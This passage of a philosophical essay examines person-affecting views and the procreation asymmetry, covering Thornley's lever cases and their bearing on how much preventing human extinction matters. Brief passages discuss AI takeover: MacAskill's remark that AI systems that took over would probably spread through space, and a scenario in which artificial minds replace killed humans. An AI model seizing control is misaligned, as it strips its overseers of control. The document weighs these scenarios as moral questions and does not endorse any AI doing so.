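Actualism suggests what the reason could be. When the only alternative is Bobby, Amy at 1 has no complaint, because she could not have had a better life. If she could have had 10, she does have a complaint. If we create both, Bobby has a complaint because he could have had 100. Only Bobby at 100 has no complaint. Cherry pie doesn't affect the case for apple in a comparable way, so I think St. Jules is right that the analogy is misleading. As a practical concession, St. Jules suggests that someone indifferent between Amy and Bobby should choose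 Bobby in case another option turns up later, so a narrow theorist may often have to act like a wide one.

### Thornley's two levers

Wide theorists already require us to create Bobby instead of Amy, so they avoid that problem. Thornley challenges them with a case involving two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at 1, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby, who would otherwise exist at 100. We first make an irreversible decision about Amy, then decide about Bobby. Each choice seems optional by itself on a person-affecting view, since we may create a happy person or not. It would follow that we may pull both levers, leaving Amy at 1 and no Bobby.

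Suppose someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither. We are then choosing between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, and a wide theorist says that pulling both is wrong. But pulling both has the same effect on Amy and Bobby whether or not the levers are tied, so Thornley thinks the verdict should be the same.

A wide theorist could forbid pulling both levers even when they are separate, but then past choices start to matter. If a friend asks whether to have a child, you would need to know about the friend's earlier decisions. Perhaps the friend once declined to have a child who would have been happier still. It would now be wrong to have this one, however wonderful the child's life would be. One could make the verdict depend on what the friend foresaw or intended at the time, which helps with some cases, but Thornley argues that every wide theorist must let either the tying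 of the levers or past choices matter:

1. On a wide view, pulling both levers is wrong when someone has tied them together.
2. If tying makes no difference, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate. So once we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
3. If past choices make no difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
4. But pulling the right lever just means declining to create Bobby. We would therefore have to create him, which contradicts the claim that creating happy people is optional.

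St. Jules replied by comparing the case to Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver who can read faces will take you to town only if you are really going to pay $100 on arrival. Once in town you will have no reason to pay, so the driver will leave you behind unless you can bind yourself in advance. Similarly, someone who creates Amy should first bind themselves to creating Bobby as well. If they don't, they make their mistake before creating Amy. Once Amy exists, only Bobby's existence still depends on their choice, and they are free to create him or not.

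Thornley answered that the hitchhiker has an obvious reason to make the commitment, because it is best for the hitchhiker. It is harder to say whom the commitment about Bobby would benefit, since it does nothing for Amy. If it benefits Bobby, then existing is better for him than not existing, which gives us some reason to say that we should create him even when Amy is not involved. Thornley added that if we cannot bind ourselves, the wide theorist again has to choose between letting past choices matter and letting it matter whether the levers are tied together.

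On the first point, St. Jules said that the commitment can be better "for people" in the wide sense without being better for Amy or for Bobby, and sketched an argument for this based on Frick's comparison with promises. Making a promise you will keep is better than making one you will break, but not better than making no promise. Likewise, creating Bobby at 100 can be better than creating Amy at 1 without being better than creating no one. This explains how a wide view can be coherent, though it still doesn't identify a particular person who is better off.

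On the second point, St. Jules accepted that tying the levers matters and didn't find this very objectionable. Any plan that ends with only Amy is wrong as long as we can still bring about Bobby's existence without Amy's. Once we have irreversibly pulled one lever, we can no longer do that, so pulling the other is permissible. In a variant with four buttons that create Amy, Bobby, both or neither, the same rule makes it wrong to press the button for Amy alone, because there is a button for Bobby alone.

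The rule is consistent, but it lets someone reach an outcome they were not allowed to plan. They could create Amy while sincerely planning to create Bobby, then change their mind, and the rule would permit each decision when they made it. St. Jules can criticise them for failing to commit, but if they had no way to commit, it isn't clear what they did wrong.

Sequences also provide an argument against the asymmetry itself. In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein argues that we have reason to perform a sequence of actions that simply creates a happy person, and that plausible principles about sequences then give us some reason to create a happy person directly. St. Jules already judges a plan differently from its steps, so the natural reply would be to reject one of those principles.

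St. Jules thought Dasgupta's method, with precommitment where necessary, was among the few person-affecting views that could survive Thornley's arguments. St. Jules believed one could still justify it independently, but that it needed more scrutiny. Thornley replied that the combination was worth more thought.

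## What follows for preventing human extinction

St. Jules thinks the asymmetry's most important practical consequence is probably that preventing extinction matters less than it does on the total view. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) compares two futures. If life on Earth ended within a century, about 8 billion people would die and nobody would live after them. If things went well, there might be 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future people, or vastly more. On the total view, even a one-in-a-million chance of that many extra lives could be worth as much as the welfare of everyone now alive. But if a good life is no reason to create someone, the absence of happy future people doesn't count against extinction, which is then bad mainly because of the 8 billion deaths.

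### Two projects compared

Some invented figures show how far apart the views are. Suppose there are 8 billion people alive and 10 quadrillion possible future people, each life is worth 1, and survival is otherwise nearly certain. One project cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The other doesn't affect survival but has a 0.01% chance of making every future life 1% better.

| Project | Total view | Wide asymmetric view | Narrow asymmetric view |
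|---|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk by 0.01 points | 1 trillion | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.01% chance of lives 1% better | 10 billion | 10 billion | Almost nothing |

The first project saves 800,000 present people in expectation and adds 1 trillion future ones. A total theorist counts both groups and prefers this project by 100 to 1. Someone with a wide asymmetric view counts only the 800,000 present people, so they prefer the second project by 12,500 to 1.

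On a narrow view, making good future lives better has almost no value, because an action that improved the whole future would also change who lived in it. The narrow theorist therefore agrees with the total theorist that ensuring survival is the better project, but values it less than a millionth as much. So the asymmetry moves priority from survival to improving good future lives only if combined with a wide view, and St. Jules has reported growing sympathy for narrow views.

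These figures multiply lives by probabilities, a step that a defender of the asymmetry can't take for granted. Standard expected utility theory assumes a transitive ranking, and the asymmetry strongly suggests that there isn't one. Thomas addresses this with three principles. It doesn't matter which person faces a given pair of outcomes, or which of several equally likely states of the world they face it in. It also doesn't matter if we multiply the number of people while keeping the same pattern of interests. Thomas's main result is that, given these principles, a theory of choices without risk also settles choices with risk.

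Thomas applies this to a wide view that adds up the effect on necessary people, the effect on contingent people (up to the number who exist under both options), and the welfare of any surplus people, but only if it is negative. When there is risk, the view uses expected numbers and expected welfare. For the two projects, this gives 800,000 and 10 billion, as in the table.

I have also assumed that both projects have the same chance of making a difference. Mogensen questioned this kind of assumption in Tremlett's symposium. Extinction is permanent, but the effects of changing values or institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. St. Jules suggested that one person might find it easier to slightly change the values that get locked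 in than to prevent extinction. On the wide asymmetric view, the two projects would tie if the second project's chance of success fell to 1 in 125 million.

### St. Jules's case at the symposium

On 17 March 2025, St. Jules made an argument based on the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people." Preventing extinction would save billions of humans, which is presumably good for them. But if we survive, our descendants could be astronomically numerous, so St. Jules argued that it seems better to prioritise their welfare.

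St. Jules added that aliens complicate this. Our descendants might use resources that aliens would otherwise use, help the aliens, or end up in conflict with them. MacAskill pointed out that our actions today do not affect which aliens will exist, so leaving them our resources could benefit specific individuals. On a narrow view, this gives aliens a claim on us that most of our descendants lack. St. Jules was also unsure whether we should want to save other animals, whose lives may be bad on average. It therefore matters whether an extinction event would kill only humans or all animals.

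Another commenter argued that prioritising our descendants was compatible with ensuring our survival, because a global moratorium on artificial superintelligence would serve both aims. It would protect us for the next decade or so, reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), and leave time to prevent s-risks that humans might cause, such as factory farming in space colonies.

St. Jules accepted this but was not convinced that a moratorium was the best way to reduce s-risks at the margin. It might even backfire, because more groups would have time to catch up on research and build data centres. More of them could then be ready to train frontier models when the moratorium ended, and conflicts between them could cause enormous suffering. The commenter replied that a proper moratorium would make such research as taboo as eugenics and would end only by global consensus. St. Jules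 asked whether a country could opt out, with others following, and whether we should trust even a global consensus about s-risks. The commenter thought that the superpowers could enforce the ban on others, and said we should not trust the consensus but it would be far better than what we have now.

Neither of them estimated how likely a moratorium was to backfire. Someone with the total view might support it for its effect on survival alone, but for St. Jules its effect on s-risks could be decisive.

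### Does the view favour extinction?

If bad lives count against survival and good future lives do not count for it, extinction can look attractive. Thomas illustrates this with a choice about Adam, who stands for the current generation. Adam can live alone with a welfare of 10, or he can have the same life alongside Eve and Cain, who have good lives, and Abel, who has a welfare of −1. Abel has a complaint if he is created, but nobody has a complaint if Adam lives alone. Any long future will include people like Abel, so the same reasoning seems to imply that we should prevent such a future.

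Thomas does not find this compelling, because the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating the group even though they cannot require it. Thomas later stated two principles along these lines, both for cases where creating people affects nobody else:

- **Group-level asymmetry:** We ought not to create a group whose average welfare would certainly be negative. If the average would certainly be positive, we may create the group or not.
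- **Expectational asymmetry:** We ought not to create people who would all have negative expected welfare. If they would all have positive expected welfare, we may create them or not.

The first principle lets happy people in a group offset unhappy ones, and the second lets a person's chance of a good life offset the risk of a bad one. St. Jules combines them into a single test of whether the group's expected total welfare is positive. A mostly happy future passes this test, so we may allow it, and the 8 billion people alive today still give us a reason to prevent extinction. Pummer likewise accepts moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that any of it comes from the happiness of possible future people.

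How much the present generation may sacrifice for survival is a separate matter. Suppose Adam's welfare would drop from 10 to 9 if Eve, Cain and Abel came to exist, all with good lives. On what Thomas calls a "hard" view, we ought not to create them, while on a "soft" view we may. Someone with a hard view would therefore object to present people sacrificing more for survival than it is worth to them, at least if the only further benefit is that more happy people will exist.

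But the stricter rule, which allows no offsetting and which St. Jules also finds intuitive, can reverse the conclusion about preventing extinction. Suppose one in a million of the future lives in the example, or 10 billion, would be bad, with a value of −1 each. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points still saves 800,000 present people in expectation, but it also adds 1 million bad lives. The project is then worth −200,000 under the strict rule, compared with 800,000 if offsetting is allowed.

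Pummer's position is in between. Pummer suspects that billions of very happy lives could justify creating one person who suffers for 60 years, but thinks that no number of barely happy lives could.

Someone who accepts the strict rule would not necessarily try to cause extinction. In the comments on *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025), John Salter said he expected the far future to be bad on average, and Greg Colbourn asked why he would not then work to increase the risk of extinction. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. St. Jules pointed out that one could still try to persuade people not to work on reducing the risk, which seems to break no such rule. I think St. Jules is right that the asymmetry need not favour extinction, but this depends on allowing offsetting, which St. Jules's own intuitions don't clearly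 support.

### Replacing humans with artificial minds

Human extinction need not leave the world empty. Tremlett's debate defined "our" extinction as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future without humans could still count as survival if other minds replaced them. In 2024 St. Jules described three futures that test what person-affecting theorists should think of this:

| Future | 8 billion current humans | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
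|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | None |
| Servants | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each |
| Replacement | Die early, at 10 each | Do not exist | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |

In Replacement, someone kills the current humans, and the artificial minds are not copies of them. Presentists and narrow necessitarians choose Servants, which is best for the current humans. The total view and many wide views favour Replacement. A trillion future individuals are each better off by 9,000 in Replacement than in Humans only, though they are artificial minds instead of humans. The current humans lose 990 each, but their total loss is less than a thousandth of the gain.

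St. Jules did not find that verdict very counterintuitive. St. Jules argued that people today should make some sacrifices for future generations, even if doing so changes who the future people are, and that it is not obvious why they must be human. But Replacement might still be too unfair to existing humans, St. Jules thought. The wide-leaning version of Dasgupta's method avoids that verdict. Servants and Replacement have the same number of individuals, so the first step eliminates Servants, and the second selects Humans only, for the sake of the current humans.

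This protection can fail, however, if the first step uses the list of impartial theories described earlier. The total and average views both rank Replacement above Humans only, so if they are the only theories listed, the method selects Replacement. Adding a theory that gives absolute priority to the worst off would prevent Humans only from being ruled out, because nobody in that outcome has less than 1,000. Whether St. Jules's preferred approach permits killing all humans can therefore depend on which impartial theories are on the list.

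### Mogensen's four outcomes

The symposium also included an argument against the premise behind all of this, that adding happy people does not make things better. Mogensen presented it and thought it came from Thomas, who may have got it from Francis. There are four possible people, and a dash means that a person does not exist:

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
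| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

1. B and C are equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same welfare levels.
2. D is at least as good as C, because the same people exist in both and the total is 9 in each.
3. D is therefore at least as good as B.
4. D is not better than A, because it only adds a happy person.
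5. So B is not better than A.

But B replaces a miserable person with two happy ones, and Mogensen finds it absurd to deny that this is better. Defenders of the asymmetry should also find this hard to deny, since they think creating miserable people is bad.

Mogensen described D as having a higher total than C. With these numbers the totals are equal, but the argument still works. It also works if we raise the 6 to 60, because on the view being criticized, adding a happy person is no improvement, however happy they are. Using 60 would help answer someone who thinks C is better than D because nobody in C is miserable.

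Lukas Gloor, another commenter, objected to the second step. If the people in C already exist, we should want to change C into D. But if we are planning the population of an empty planet, Gloor thinks we could defend choosing either one, because the interests of merely possible people do not settle the matter.

A defender of the asymmetry could also let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available. Mogensen replied that outcomes can happen without anyone choosing between them, leaving no set of options for the ranking to depend on. St. Jules was inclined to apply the same person-affecting rules to a set of possible outcomes whether or not anyone was choosing. This is consistent, but it means that how one natural event ranks against another can depend on what else might have happened.

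In a partial concession, St. Jules also said the example seemed "pretty compelling" as evidence against "the good", meaning a single ordering of outcomes. If there is no such ordering, the figures for the two projects can measure only how strong our reasons are, not how much better the world would be.

Pummer's theory is about which acts are permissible, and it does not rank outcomes. Pummer also denies that we can be required to do something merely because it would make the world better. On Pummer's view, someone could therefore accept Mogensen's argument, regard extinction as an enormous loss of value, and still deny that the happiness of future people obliges us to prevent it.

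### Moral uncertainty

A person who is unsure which view is right might weigh each by how likely they think it is. When populations are large, this tends to favour the total view, because much more is at stake if it is correct. In the example, cutting extinction risk is worth 1 trillion on the total view and 800,000 on the wide asymmetric view, while improving future lives is worth 10 billion on both. Cutting extinction risk therefore has the higher expected value if the person's confidence in the total view is above about 1%.

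St. Jules came closest to answering this in the symposium with the statement of near-certainty described earlier. If "~100%" means more than 99%, St. Jules can do this calculation and still prefer the second project. But a 2% chance of coming to accept the total view after ideal reflection would reverse the result, and OscarD's reasons for humility make such a chance difficult to rule out. A better reply is that the calculation needs a common unit for two theories that disagree about what counts, and neither theory supplies one. The tipping point also depends on the size of the improvement, and would be about 10% if the second project made future lives 10% better instead of 1%.

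Tremlett's less mathematical version of the argument is that most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, while no other way of shaping the future has such wide support. Tremlett also worried that the future we would choose today might seem bad to later generations, as past visions of the future seem bad to us. St. Jules can agree that saving 8 billion people has wide support and still think that other work matters more.

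### The turn away from extinction in 2026

Some longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the very long-run future, have reached a similar priority without the asymmetry. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In one of the paper's examples, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable. With the figures above, a total theorist would value the lower risk at about 100 trillion lives and count the worse future as a loss equivalent to 500 trillion, and so should reject the world government.

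Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests several reasons for the change. Aligning AI with human goals looks more promising than some people expected. AI progress has been gradual enough for people to plan how to seize control of powerful systems, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. Hutchinson also cites worse governance in the United States, but suspects that the shift is partly social and is unsure how far to follow it.

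In reply, MacAskill estimated a chance of under 1% that an event by 2100 would prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance of over 50% of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of our civilisation. Part of the reason is that AI systems that took over would probably spread through space, so MacAskill sees AI safety as a matter of who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

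A total theorist can accept any of these arguments without giving up the total view, and could prioritize reducing extinction risk again if extinction became much more likely or easier to prevent. In the example with two projects, someone with the wide asymmetric view would need much stronger evidence to do the same, because cutting extinction risk would have to become 12,500 times as effective to match the other project.
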